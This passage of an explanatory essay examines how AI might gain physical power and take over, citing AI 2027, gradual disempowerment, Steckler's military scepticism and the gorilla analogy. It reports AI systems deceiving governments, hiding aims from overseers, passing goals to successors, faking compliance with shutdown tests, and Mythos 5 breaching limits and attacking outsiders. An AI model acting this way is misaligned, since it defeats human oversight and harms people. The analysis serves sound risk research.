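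The theorem also concerns agents that always make the best choice for their goals, and trained systems don't always do that. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) partly answered this objection by extending the result to many imperfect decision-makers, provided that changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. The extended result does not show which settings training is likely to produce.

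However, the case for convergence holds even if goals are not random, because people will deliberately give machines goals that call for resources, such as raising a company's profits or winning a war. They will also expect the machines to observe limits that nobody has fully written down, and Mythos 5 disregarded such limits in July. An agent told to raise profits for 20 years could use almost any money, energy or influence it could get, however ordinary its training. The danger then depends more on how reliably the limits hold and how long the agent has to pursue its goal than on how strange the goal is.

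### Developing technology without an overall aim

Perhaps nobody needs to build agents with 20-year goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative he called comprehensive AI services. A service does one kind of task with limited time and resources, delivers the result and stops. It may do that task far better than any person without having any aim beyond it.

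To develop the sodium battery, one service would propose materials, another would design the cell, and a third would plan the experiments. Others would check their work for mistakes. People would compare the competing plans and decide which to pay for. Drexler included services that develop new AI services, so AI research could speed up in the same way. If he is right, machines could do all the technical work of invention without any part of the system wanting a battery or the land to build a million of them.

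This is a serious objection to the idea that passing the technology threshold would by itself produce machines with large ends of their own. Karnofsky's PASTA could also consist of separate AIs, but some of them would be managers, and a manager that runs a battery project for five years has to keep pursuing an objective, spend a budget and work around setbacks. Even if its designers call it a service, it would have many of the properties that concern Bostrom.

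The usual reply to Drexler is economic. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which act for themselves will beat systems which only advise, because they don't have to wait for people and can learn more by choosing which data to gather and which experiments to run. If the battery project required 500 decisions in a row and each took one working day to approve, the approvals alone would take about two years. A competitor that let an agent decide would save nearly all of that time. Anthropic expects some institutions to become "agent-only" where agents are faster or cheaper.

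This pressure is real, and companies already sell agents partly on how long they can work unattended. But customers pay for agents that pursue the customer's long-term goals, and an agent that attacks strangers while doing so is a liability. Companies can also compete without automating every decision. A company could let an agent choose the thickness of an electrode but require a person to approve a new factory, which would delay a project that takes years by only a few days. The pressure to remove people is greatest where decisions are frequent and rivals act quickly, as in financial trading or war.

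Vaid's experiments give Drexler some support. The cheating mostly did not carry over when a fresh agent took up the next problem with only notes from the last one, which is roughly how a bounded service would work. Restarting agents this way is cheap, but it loses much of what they have learned about a project, and a customer with a five-year battery programme would have to pay for them to learn it again.

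## How could machines begin to reshape the world?

An AI system with a long-term aim of its own would start with no mines, factories or land. People would have to hand these over, or the system would have to buy, build or seize them. Writers on AI have described at least five ways this might happen, which differ mainly in how much people would help. A real case could combine several.

### Handing over decisions because it pays

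*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the world without any machine trying to take it. It starts from the idea that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, pay for labour has been around 60 per cent of national output for over a century. Workers spend their wages, so firms make what workers want to buy. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which has given even autocrats a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content.

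If AI does most work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. A firm that has people check every investment loses business to one that lets AI decide. Students see less point in learning skills that machines are about to acquire, so fewer people could take the work back later. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies can use their profits to lobby against limits.

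Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of income that people control falls from all of it to a fifth. People are then twice as rich and may see nothing wrong, but their disempowerment is relative because they direct only a fifth of economic activity. It could become absolute because the supply of land has not grown tenfold. If AI operations use the other four-fifths of income to bid for the same fields and power lines, people might struggle to afford food and housing while enjoying almost unlimited entertainment.

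One objection is that when wages fall, profits rise, and profits belong to shareholders, who are people. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise, and that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. The first possibility is more worrying because it requires no change in the law. Shareholders can lose control of a company they still own by approving whatever the AI recommends. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A long pause would presumably give institutions time to adapt.

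Delegation on this scale needs AI that can replace most people at most work, but the machines would not have to conspire. Statisticians could track it, because labour's share of income would fall and households would spend a larger share of their budgets on land and energy. A regulator could also count how many large decisions a named person could still reverse.

Stopping it would be harder, because no single company or event would be to blame. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the effort would have to go into managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals but say that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They add that making each AI system faithful to its designers would not be enough.

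### Machines as managers

An AI that has money but can't do physical work can hire people to do it. Forethought describes an industrial explosion that starts this way, and acknowledges that the higher productivity might leave workers with less freedom. The AI would normally be acting for the owners of the firm using it. It would be pursuing its own ends if, for example, it steered contracts to suppliers that expanded its computing power while giving the owners a plausible commercial reason.

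Workers might not notice that they were helping an AI reshape the world for its own ends. An electrician who wires a building needs the drawings and the fee, and rarely asks what the building is for. An AI could divide a project among a hundred contractors, each of whom would see an ordinary job. Large firms already divide work this way, so the AI could keep its purpose secret with little effort.

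The AI would need a bank account and a legal identity, or a person or company to sign on its behalf. That makes this route fairly easy to interrupt once somebody notices, because banks can freeze accounts, inspectors can refuse permits, and workers can stay at home. Noticing is difficult, because payrolls and planning applications look much the same whether a person or an AI drafted them. Governments could require every company to name a person who understands its large purchases and is responsible for them, but this would help only if that person did not just rely on the AI to explain them.

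### The build-up in AI 2027

An AI would not need to hide its factories if a government wanted them built. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors, describes such a case in one of its two endings, in which the leading American company decides not to slow down. The company's AI, Agent-5, convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. During 2028 both governments set up special economic zones, waive the usual rules and let AI plan production. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay, and Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

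In 2029 the two AIs negotiate an end to the arms race. A single successor replaces both. It supposedly serves both countries but secretly serves the AIs' own ends. The robots fill the zones, then more zones and large parts of the ocean. In 2030 the successor easily gets permission to build where people live, despite the pollution. A few months later it kills nearly everyone because they are in the way.

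A million robots a month is 12 million a year, four to eight times what Denain and Rivière considered clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and the scenario reaches that rate two years earlier. The comparison is rough, since they counted only humanoids and assumed that people would still run the factories, while in the scenario a superintelligence runs something like a war economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the story is close to their single most likely course, but that the authors' median dates for human-level AI were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors, sets out the sceptics' alternative, in which the whole process could take decades because shortages of computing power slow AI's improvement, and construction times and regulation slow its use.

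A build-up of this kind needs two governments that fear each other more than they fear their own AI. Satellites could easily photograph a zone full of factories, but in the scenario the zones appear too late for this to help. According to *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control, and the zones do not exist until 2028. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president turns them down because his side is winning.

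People would do better to intervene early, while a government is still deciding whom to believe about the enemy's weapons. Intelligence from sources other than the AI, and direct talks between the two governments, would make it harder for the AI to exploit their fears. Later, every new zone would still need official permission, but officials would be relying on the AI's advice about whether to grant it.

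### Drexler, Smalley and molecular manufacturing

The zones take up so much room because ordinary industry needs mines, power stations and thousands of kinds of machine. A technology that built things molecule by molecule might need far less. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler proposed "molecular assemblers", devices that would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions. If assemblers could make more assemblers, a laboratory might be enough to start an industry. Drexler also warned there that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines were a basic threat to life on Earth.

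Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought such assemblers were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which he and Drexler argued about it. Smalley had written that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to all fit and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes carry out precise chemistry in living cells without them, because atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours.

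Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He wrote that enzymes work in water and cannot make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. They would use computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices, and each device could carry out millions of steps a second. He argued that holding the molecules in the right position would prevent most unwanted reactions.

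Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He said the reactions that worked reliably would make up "a very, very short list". Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints a June 2004 letter in which Drexler said that no scientist had been willing to endorse the core of Smalley's argument about water.

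Recent experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, bear directly on this dispute. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) stood molecules, each carrying a pair of carbon atoms, upright on a silicon surface. At 4 degrees above absolute zero and with the voltage off, they brought a flat silicon chip up to one molecule and drew it away, leaving the carbon pair at a prepared spot on the chip. This succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts (93 per cent). Later steps, which placed more pairs alongside or joined them to carbon already there, succeeded between 84 and 97 per cent of the time. The largest pattern was an X made of 18 carbon atoms.

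Drexler was therefore right that position and mechanical force can direct a reaction without water, enzymes or fingers, but Smalley's remark about the short list has some support too. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind only 54 per cent of the time. They then redesigned the molecule, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, and the new version removed a silicon atom from the chip in all 163 attempts. So chemists can make these reactions reliable, but so far each one has needed its own specially designed molecule or surface. The longest sequence in that work removed about ten atoms.

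A useful machine would need far more steps. At 93 per cent a step, a hundred placements in a row would all succeed only about once in 1,400 tries, unless the device could find and repair its mistakes. Speed is an even bigger problem. A single device that placed a pair of carbon atoms a million times a second would take about 800 million years to lay down one gram. Molecular manufacturing therefore depends on devices that build enormous numbers of other devices, and nobody has made a device that can do this.

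An AI that took this route would need a very good laboratory and time for a long series of experiments. Outsiders might notice only that the laboratory was buying unusual instruments. The laboratory's owners could stop the work by controlling who operates the equipment and by refusing experiments whose purpose nobody can explain. But chemistry may be the greater obstacle, since nobody yet knows whether a self-copying device of Drexler's kind can work. The partly biological machines that Cotra has in mind have a better precedent in living cells, which already copy themselves.

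### Taking military power

A machine might use force if people refused to supply it. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that sufficiently capable AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity if it had that aim. Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* describes how AI might get the opportunity. Every country's military would eventually depend wholly on AI to defend against other countries' AI. Developers would probably train these systems in similar ways, so American and Chinese systems might share faults and cooperate against both governments.

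Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer and now a research scholar at GovAI, thinks an AI takeover would be much harder than many people in AI safety suppose. His paper, *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), answers Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt, Carl Shulman and others. AI would have to want to take over and be able to defeat or deter armies, and people would have to be careless enough to let it. Steckler considers three methods, which AI might combine. It could take control of existing weapons, build its own, or threaten and persuade commanders until they stood down.

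Existing weapons are hard for a computer program to attack. The United States has more than two million troops, and people operate and guard most of its equipment and keep it off the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most drones described as AI-enabled still have human pilots, and someone must switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

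Replacing all this with weapons that AI could control would take a long time. The Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. The Army took 12 years to introduce a new fitness test, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, August 2026), which describes eight kinds of barrier, from technical limits to bureaucracy. In Ukraine, AI navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, but every drone still needs at least one human pilot.

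Choosing targets is different because it is mostly desk work. According to an official at an American intelligence agency, whom Steckler cites, image-recognition software raised the number of targets its staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. One officer approving 5,000 targets a day without sleeping would have about 17 seconds for each. Many officers share the work, but at that pace people could keep control of the weapons while AI in effect decided where to point them. Steckler would reply that faster targeting has not changed how America fights and did not bring strategic success in Iran.

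Overall, he argues that AI could perhaps overcome any one obstacle but is unlikely to overcome all of them. How unlikely depends on whether the obstacles are independent. Suppose there are five, and AI has an even chance of getting past each. If they are independent, it gets past all five about 3 per cent of the time. Now suppose there is a one in four chance of a great war, in which AI would get past each obstacle 90 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent in peacetime. The chance for each obstacle is still about even overall, but AI now gets past all five about 15 per cent of the time. Steckler's August paper gives a reason to think the obstacles are related in this way, since it says that total war against an equal would reduce most of the barriers.

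His case is strong for the next several years in peacetime, but weaker if a war or an arms race leads armies to buy large numbers of autonomous weapons. These purchases would show up in budgets, factory orders and training manuals well before the weapons were in service. Armies could keep crews in charge of weapons, keep equipment off networks, and keep testing AI properly even when rushed. Steckler wants to modernise testing and oversight but not remove them.

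People could also exploit an army's dependence on AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that company leaders, heads of state or officers could seize power with an AI workforce loyal only to them, perhaps secretly. Such a coup would serve human ends. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. That would help protect them if one company's AI had hidden loyalties, but would work less well if AIs from different suppliers shared the same faults and worked together.

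### Harm from ordinary growth

Machines could also make the Earth much worse for people just by expanding. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, that heat is about 0.04 watts per square metre, which has little effect on the global climate. After six doublings, energy use would be 1,280 terawatts and the heat about 2.5 watts per square metre. This is roughly two-thirds of the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which is nearly 4 watts per square metre. If doubled carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 3°C, a common estimate, the waste heat would eventually add about 2°C to any warming from greenhouse gases.

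At 2 per cent growth a year, six doublings take a little over 200 years. They would take six years if machines already used most of the world's energy and their industry doubled every year, as it does in some forecasts for automated factories.

The calculation assumes that the climate responds to waste heat much as it does to carbon dioxide. It gives an average for the whole planet, but places near the machines would get far hotter than the rest. It also assumes that the energy comes from sources such as nuclear power or fossil fuels, which release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored, whereas wind turbines only redirect energy that would have become heat anyway.

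The heat that solar panels add depends on the surface they cover. Over dark ocean they would add very little, because the water would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Pale desert sand reflects much more. If a panel there turns 20 per cent of the sunlight into electricity and absorbs an extra 30 per cent that the sand would have reflected, it adds one and a half times as much heat as the electricity it supplies. If panels produced 40 watts per square metre on average, supplying 1,280 terawatts would also take 32 million square kilometres of them, an area slightly larger than Africa.

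Growth might continue past six doublings, as Forethought thinks world energy use could rise 1,000 to 10,000 times. A thousandfold rise from nuclear power would add 39 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, about ten times the heating from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

Moving the industry into space would avoid most of this. A factory in orbit or on the Moon radiates its heat into space, and its solar panels take up no farmland. But any power it beamed to Earth would still end up as heat here. Machines would also have to build rockets and much other industry on Earth first, unless something as small as NASA's 100-ton lunar seed were enough. An owner or machine that cared only about output would probably use the cheaper sites on Earth first. In *AI 2027*, the robots fill much of the land and sea while they are still preparing to leave.

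People could limit this kind of growth with a tax or a cap on energy use, as long as the machines and their owners obeyed. Waste heat is easier to undo than carbon dioxide, because it stops when the machines stop.

### Whose ends does a data centre serve?

If people ordered all six doublings, the heat would be their own mistake, and machines would not have crossed the reshaping threshold. It can be hard to tell from outside whether people or machines are reshaping the world for their own ends. Data centres already use land and electricity for calculations that few of their neighbours understand, and someone who knew nothing about the customers might conclude that the machines were building for themselves.

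At present, people control data centres. People and companies pay for the computing, investors build the centres for profit, and the owners can switch them off. Neighbours who object to a data centre may fail to stop it, but their dispute is with other people rather than with machines.

It is less clear whom an economy serves when the customers are AI agents. One company's agent might rent computing power to run 50 more agents, some of which advise other companies to rent more. The payments would eventually trace back to a shareholder, who may not have wanted any of this activity. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy devoted almost entirely to vast computing infrastructure and "human-irrelevant goals". Its buildings might look the same from the outside as those of an economy that served people well.

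A fall in demand for computing could help investigators separate a machine's ends from its owners' ends, because the owners would then want fewer data centres, while an AI planner that steered towards more computing power would keep finding reasons to build them. Auditors could compare the planner's forecasts with what customers later bought. An unbiased planner's forecasts should be too high about as often as too low. The odds of the planners at 20 separate companies all being too high by luck would be about one in a million.

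Even that would not prove that the machines had ends of their own. Human planners also get carried away together during investment booms, and AI may have learned this from them. The AI planners might also share one supplier that sells computing power, so that their bias served its shareholders. A secret loyalty of the kind Forethought describes would look similar. Auditors would need records of how the supplier trained the system, and comparisons with planners whose suppliers had nothing to gain, to rule out these explanations.

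An order to stop gives more direct evidence. An owner could close a data centre that the AI had argued for keeping, then check whether the AI cut the power, told the truth about what was running there, and refrained from moving the work elsewhere. One obedient shutdown would prove little, because a capable system might recognise the test and comply. Owners would have to repeat it without warning, including when stopping would thwart a goal the system appeared to be pursuing.

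A system can pass all these tests and still leave people without control. Each owner might be able to close a data centre but not do so for fear of losing business to a competitor. Construction could then continue even if most owners wanted it to stop and no machine had disobeyed anyone. In that case the test would be whether a government, or several acting together, could pass and enforce a limit on new data centres.

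## Why is this point, rather than another, thought critical for risk?

A government that wanted to limit data centres could stop deliveries of chips and transformers. The centres would eventually stop running, even if the machines inside them ignored every order. People have this power because the machines need things that only people can supply. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to grow sharply once machines can supply these things themselves.

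Price and his colleagues suggested this argument in 2012 without setting it out step by step. With some help from later writers, it comes to five premises:

1. People are safe from machines partly because machines need them.
2. Machines that could develop and build their own technology would no longer need people.
3. The ends of such machines may differ from people's ends.
4. Machines pursuing those ends would compete with people for land, energy and materials.
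5. People could not reverse the result.

The 2012 announcement mentioned only computers that write programs and develop technologies. Machines that could design a chip factory but not build or run one would still need people. The argument therefore requires self-sufficient AI, which could keep itself going if everyone died. This places the critical point later than the point at which machines can develop technology as well as humans do.

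### Does needing people hold machines back?

A post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI may lead, responds to Yudkowsky's scenario in which humanity loses a conflict with a very capable AI and everyone on Earth falls dead within the same second. The post argues that if this happened today, the AI would soon stop running too. Power stations would fail without their staff. Processors in data centres last about five to seven years, and replacements come from a supply chain in which a few firms in different parts of the world control each step.

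AI Impacts argues that an AI trying to learn all this work first would have to practise, because otherwise it would be staking its future on skills it had never tested. People would probably notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own electricity grid, even if they missed it lying about its goals. The AI could also persuade or force people with the skills to work for it, but it would need a great many of them, in many countries.

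One reader objected that the post overstates the AI's problems because it never tries to solve them from the AI's side. The supply of chips illustrates the objection. Suppose processors fail at random after an average of six years. Half would still work after about four years, and one in a hundred after nearly 28. An AI that could manage with 1 per cent of today's chips might have decades to learn how to make more, provided it could keep the power on. Real chips wear out, so 28 years is too long an estimate for chips in constant use, but spares in a warehouse would help. Machines could therefore survive the loss of people some time before they could fully replace them.

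This restraint also depends on the AI being able to wait safely. An AI that expected its developers to retrain it next month might prefer a one in five chance of surviving without people to a one in ten chance of keeping its goals if people remained. AI Impacts acknowledges that some humans commit murder-suicide, and that its argument covers only AI with long-term goals. An AI without such goals might not care about its own survival, but it would also have much less reason to seize power.

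A bigger weakness is that being needed protects people from extermination but not from domination. Slave-owners depended on the people they enslaved, and used violence to keep them working. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. And if machines needed ten million technicians, that would give them no reason to leave food for the other eight billion people. The technicians would have real leverage because they could refuse to work, but only if they knew what was happening and could act together.

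### Would trade protect people?

Machines that no longer needed people might still gain by trading with them, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that this applies to AI, since people are short of time and AI is short of computing power, and these limits are different enough to leave people with work to do.

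Suppose a machine can write 100 programs or cook ten meals in an hour, while a person can write one program or cook five meals. In the time each takes to cook a meal, the machine could write ten programs and the person a fifth of one. Both are better off if the machine writes programs and gives the person one program for each meal its customers need.

A person with a comparative advantage in cooking may still not earn enough to live on. Suppose anyone can run another such machine for $1 an hour, with all costs included. It cooks ten meals in that time, so nobody will pay a person more than 10 cents a meal. At five meals an hour, the person earns at most 50 cents an hour, or $5 for ten hours' work, which is not enough if a day's food and shelter cost $8.

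Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the same point with a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

Here L is labour, including any machines that can fully replace workers, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is aY/L.

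If labour grows a thousandfold, everything else stays the same and *a* is 0.6, wages fall to about 6 per cent of their former level. That is an extreme case, because machines would also build factories. If capital grows a thousandfold too, and only land is fixed, with *c* at 0.1, wages fall by half. Better technology could easily make up for that, and Epoch AI accepts that wages might hold steady or rise for many years. It expects them to fall eventually because technology must approach physical limits. Even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

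By the same formula, rent per hectare is cY/W, which rises about 500-fold in the second case. A worker's halved wage would therefore rent only a thousandth as much land as before. Better technology doesn't improve this ratio, because a higher A raises wages and rents equally, so it can help only by getting more food out of each hectare. The exact numbers depend on the formula's assumption that labour and land always keep the same shares of income, but they suggest how far machines could outbid people for farmland.

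Epoch AI guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These guesses are not derived from the formula. People who stress comparative advantage may disagree less than they seem to. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, from Noahpinion, clarifies that it claimed only that people might always have such jobs.

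Horses are the usual counterexample to the argument that comparative advantage will keep people employed. Engines put horses out of work and their numbers collapsed, even though, as critics quoted in *What about the horses* pointed out, they must still have had a comparative advantage in something. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car, and that no law of economics guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one.

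Unlike horses, people can own shares and vote for pensions. Epoch AI therefore says its forecast is about wages, not welfare, since people could live on dividends, government payments or charity. But they would then depend on property rights and governments for protection, rather than on their own usefulness. Comparative advantage explains why trading is better than not trading, but not why a much stronger party would pay for land it could take, so it offers little reassurance about machines that nobody could overrule.

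### What happened to the gorillas

Price instead pointed to gorillas. The University of Cambridge quoted him as saying that they are dying out not because people are actively hostile to them, but because "we control the environments in ways that suit us". In comments to the Associated Press, reported by Hui, he made a similar comparison with animals that people have threatened by spreading across the planet and using up what the animals live on. If he is right about gorillas, one species can badly harm another by pursuing its own ends, without any ill will.

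In *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees*, Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues (2018) measured what is killing western lowland gorillas, which make up about 99 per cent of all gorillas. Field teams spent 61,000 person-days at 59 sites counting the nests the apes sleep in. The researchers estimated that 362,000 gorillas were left in 2013, 19 per cent fewer than in 2005. If the population keeps declining by 2.7 per cent a year, four out of five will be gone in about 60 years.

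The three greatest threats to gorillas were poaching, disease and damage to the forest. The best predictor of gorilla numbers was whether a place had guards. Beside a road, the researchers' model predicted less than a third as many nests without guards as with them. It predicted about half as many nests in unguarded forest 25 kilometres from a road as in guarded forest right next to one. Some of this gap may exist because governments and timber companies post guards where gorillas are already plentiful, although the model also accounted for forest height, Ebola and human population.

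Roads do not seem to harm gorillas much in themselves. Gorillas were common along roads where there were guards, because they like the plants that grow where loggers have let in the light. Roads are dangerous because hunters use them. Plantations would be much worse, since they replace the forest completely, but less than 1 per cent of the apes' range had been set aside for oil palm.

Disease can do as much damage as guns, even where people leave gorillas alone. *How Ebola Impacts Genetics of Western Lowland Gorilla Populations* describes a group in a Congolese national park that restricts hunting and tree-felling. Observers had identified 377 gorillas there by 2002, and an Ebola outbreak in 2004 killed about 95 per cent of the population. Strindberg and colleagues predicted 75 per cent fewer nests in areas Ebola had reached, which make up about 8 per cent of the range.

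The collapse of Grauer's gorilla, a subspecies found only in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, is closer to Price's description. There were about 16,900 in the mid-1990s. Plumptre, Nixon and colleagues (2016) explain in *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* that during the war that followed, militias and miners moved into remote forests and hunted for food. Gorillas provide a lot of meat, and they are easy to track and shoot because they move in groups on the ground. The 2016 study estimated that only 3,800 were left. After a larger survey, Plumptre, Kirkby and colleagues (2021) raised the estimate to 6,800 in *Changes in Grauer's gorilla (Gorilla beringei graueri) and other primate populations*, which is still a loss of about 60 per cent.

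Price was therefore right that the miners were not hostile to gorillas. They wanted minerals and food. He was less accurate about the cause of death, since hunters kill gorillas deliberately, one at a time, and Ebola kills them without any human plan. Human control of the environment matters mostly because it brings hunters within reach of gorillas.

### Could machines simply leave people room?

One objection to the premise about competition is that machines would give up very little by sparing people. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the light the Sun emits, so machines that spread into space could leave the planet alone and still have access to almost all of the Sun's light.

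Gorillas show that a species may not be safe even when sparing it would take few resources. Their forests in western Africa cover about 650,000 square kilometres, less than half of 1 per cent of the world's land. Killing them is illegal in every country where they live, and most people elsewhere would probably be sorry if they died out. Their numbers are still falling, because a few people gain by hunting them and nobody pays for enough guards. Money does not always solve the problem either. Mitani, Abwe and colleagues note in *Future coexistence with great apes will require major changes to policy* that conservationists spent over a billion dollars on orangutans between 2000 and 2019, and orangutan numbers are still falling. Similarly, if there were many machines with different ends, having most of them well disposed towards people might not help much unless some of those were also willing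 to restrain the rest.

Mountain gorillas have done better. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) compared two sets of gorillas in the same mountains between 1967 and 2008. Those that were used to people had guards with them all day and vets to treat snare wounds and chest infections, and their numbers grew by 4.1 per cent a year. The others had only ordinary ranger patrols, and their numbers fell by 0.7 per cent a year. The parks employed about one field worker for every two gorillas. That was more than 50 per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the world average.

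Tourism paid for much of this. Mitani and colleagues report that fighting killed only one mountain gorilla during the Rwandan civil war and genocide of 1990 to 1994. Both armies kept away from the gorillas, probably because the winner would inherit the income from visitors. So one kind of gorilla did have economic value to the dominant species, enough to support about a thousand animals on a few mountains under constant supervision.

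### People build the machines

People can design AI, test it, retrain it and refuse to release it, while gorillas had none of these powers over humans. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object for related reasons to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They regard it as a powerful technology like electricity or the internet.

This is the best objection to the premise that machines' ends may differ from people's, and it limits what the comparison with gorillas can prove. Gorillas' history shows what life can be like for a species that has no control, but it isn't evidence that people will lose control, because gorillas never had any.

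However, training AI has not given people reliable control over its ends. Mythos 5's developer puts a great deal of work into its models' conduct, yet the model still attacked outsiders in a test. The premise is only that ends *may* differ, and the evidence from 2026 supports that. It does not show that a later system would have lasting ends of its own, or that developers would fail to notice them. Training gives people an advantage that gorillas never had, but they have to use it before the machines no longer need them.

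### Could people undo the result?

The Cambridge announcement warned that people might be left behind permanently, but gave no reason to think they could never recover. Rulers who looked secure have often fallen, and machines might lose power too. They might run short of something they need, fight one another, or fail in a way that gives people a chance to regain control, and some might side with people.

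The recovery of the mountain gorillas gives this hope only limited support, because the gorillas had no part in the decision to save them. The group that Robbins and colleagues studied had fallen to about 250 in 1981. According to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), the subspecies as a whole has grown from under 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000. But Senckenberg warns that these gains could quickly disappear if people stopped protecting the gorillas. Mitani and colleagues write that "humans control the means to protect great apes". If machines controlled the means to protect people, people might recover, but only if the machines allowed it.

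Extinction would certainly be permanent, but it is harder to judge whether anything short of it would be. Human regimes change partly because rulers grow old and their successors want different things, whereas a program can be replaced by an exact copy with the same aims. But exact copies also share flaws, so a single fault could bring all of them down. Of the five premises, the claim that people could not reverse the result has the least evidence, because there is no past case to study.

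### Losing control while machines still need people

Even if all five premises are true, the most dangerous moment could come before machines are self-sufficient. Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone because it is fairly well defined, and because machines would need it before they could kill everyone without destroying themselves. She finds "takeover" much harder to define, but thinks it could happen before machines are self-sufficient. She therefore thinks it would be a mistake to delay measures to align and control AI until a self-sufficient machine population clearly exists.

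For example, an AI that ran most of a company's research might influence how the company trained the AI's successors, and pass its own aims on to them, without needing any robots. If AI research sped itself up as the feedback model allows, this could happen within months, while the machines would need people to run the power stations for years afterwards. People could still cut off the supplies, but they might not know they had a reason to, and the AI would have a strong reason to keep them from finding out.

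A hostile AI's dependence on people would at least give investigators something to look for. Cotra suggests asking how such an AI would become self-sufficient. Early in 2026 she wrote that a model that tried to take over that summer would have to take steps toward self-sufficiency, and that people could watch for them. For instance, an AI might buy robots through a shell company or argue for a power station that no customer needed. This fits AI Impacts' point about practice, since physical preparations are harder to hide than intentions.

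### Harm from people who use machines

Someone who wants to do harm can use a machine that has no ends of its own. The Cambridge centre's founders worried about biotechnology as well as AI, and the two could combine. A person trying to make a dangerous virus might need a machine's help only with the design and a few difficult procedures. The machine would not need to be able to choose a problem, run a laboratory and manage a factory, because the person could do the rest. Such misuse therefore becomes possible well before the technology threshold, and making AI more obedient would not prevent it.

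Obedient machines could also free a dictator from needing most soldiers, taxpayers and workers, so the argument about dependence applies to a human ruler as well as to machines. This could happen while the robots still needed human technicians, since a regime can treat a few technicians well and ignore everyone else.

Both dangers could arrive sooner than self-sufficient AI, and neither depends on the disputed claims about machines' goals. But they may be easier to recover from, since survivors of an epidemic could rebuild and other countries might use their own machines to resist a dictator. That gives people who care most about permanent loss a reason to keep treating self-sufficiency as the critical point. Those most concerned with the next ten years would probably put misuse first. A dictatorship that machines kept in power forever would concern both groups, but the five premises leave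 it out.

### Is there a single point at all?

If people lose influence gradually, by handing over one decision after another because it benefits them, no particular day is critical. There might be a last day on which people could still have changed course, but nobody would recognise it at the time.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason to doubt that a threshold in machines' abilities decides what happens. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit the transformation more than the machines' abilities will. Their article announced STABL, a non-profit that will study these limits.

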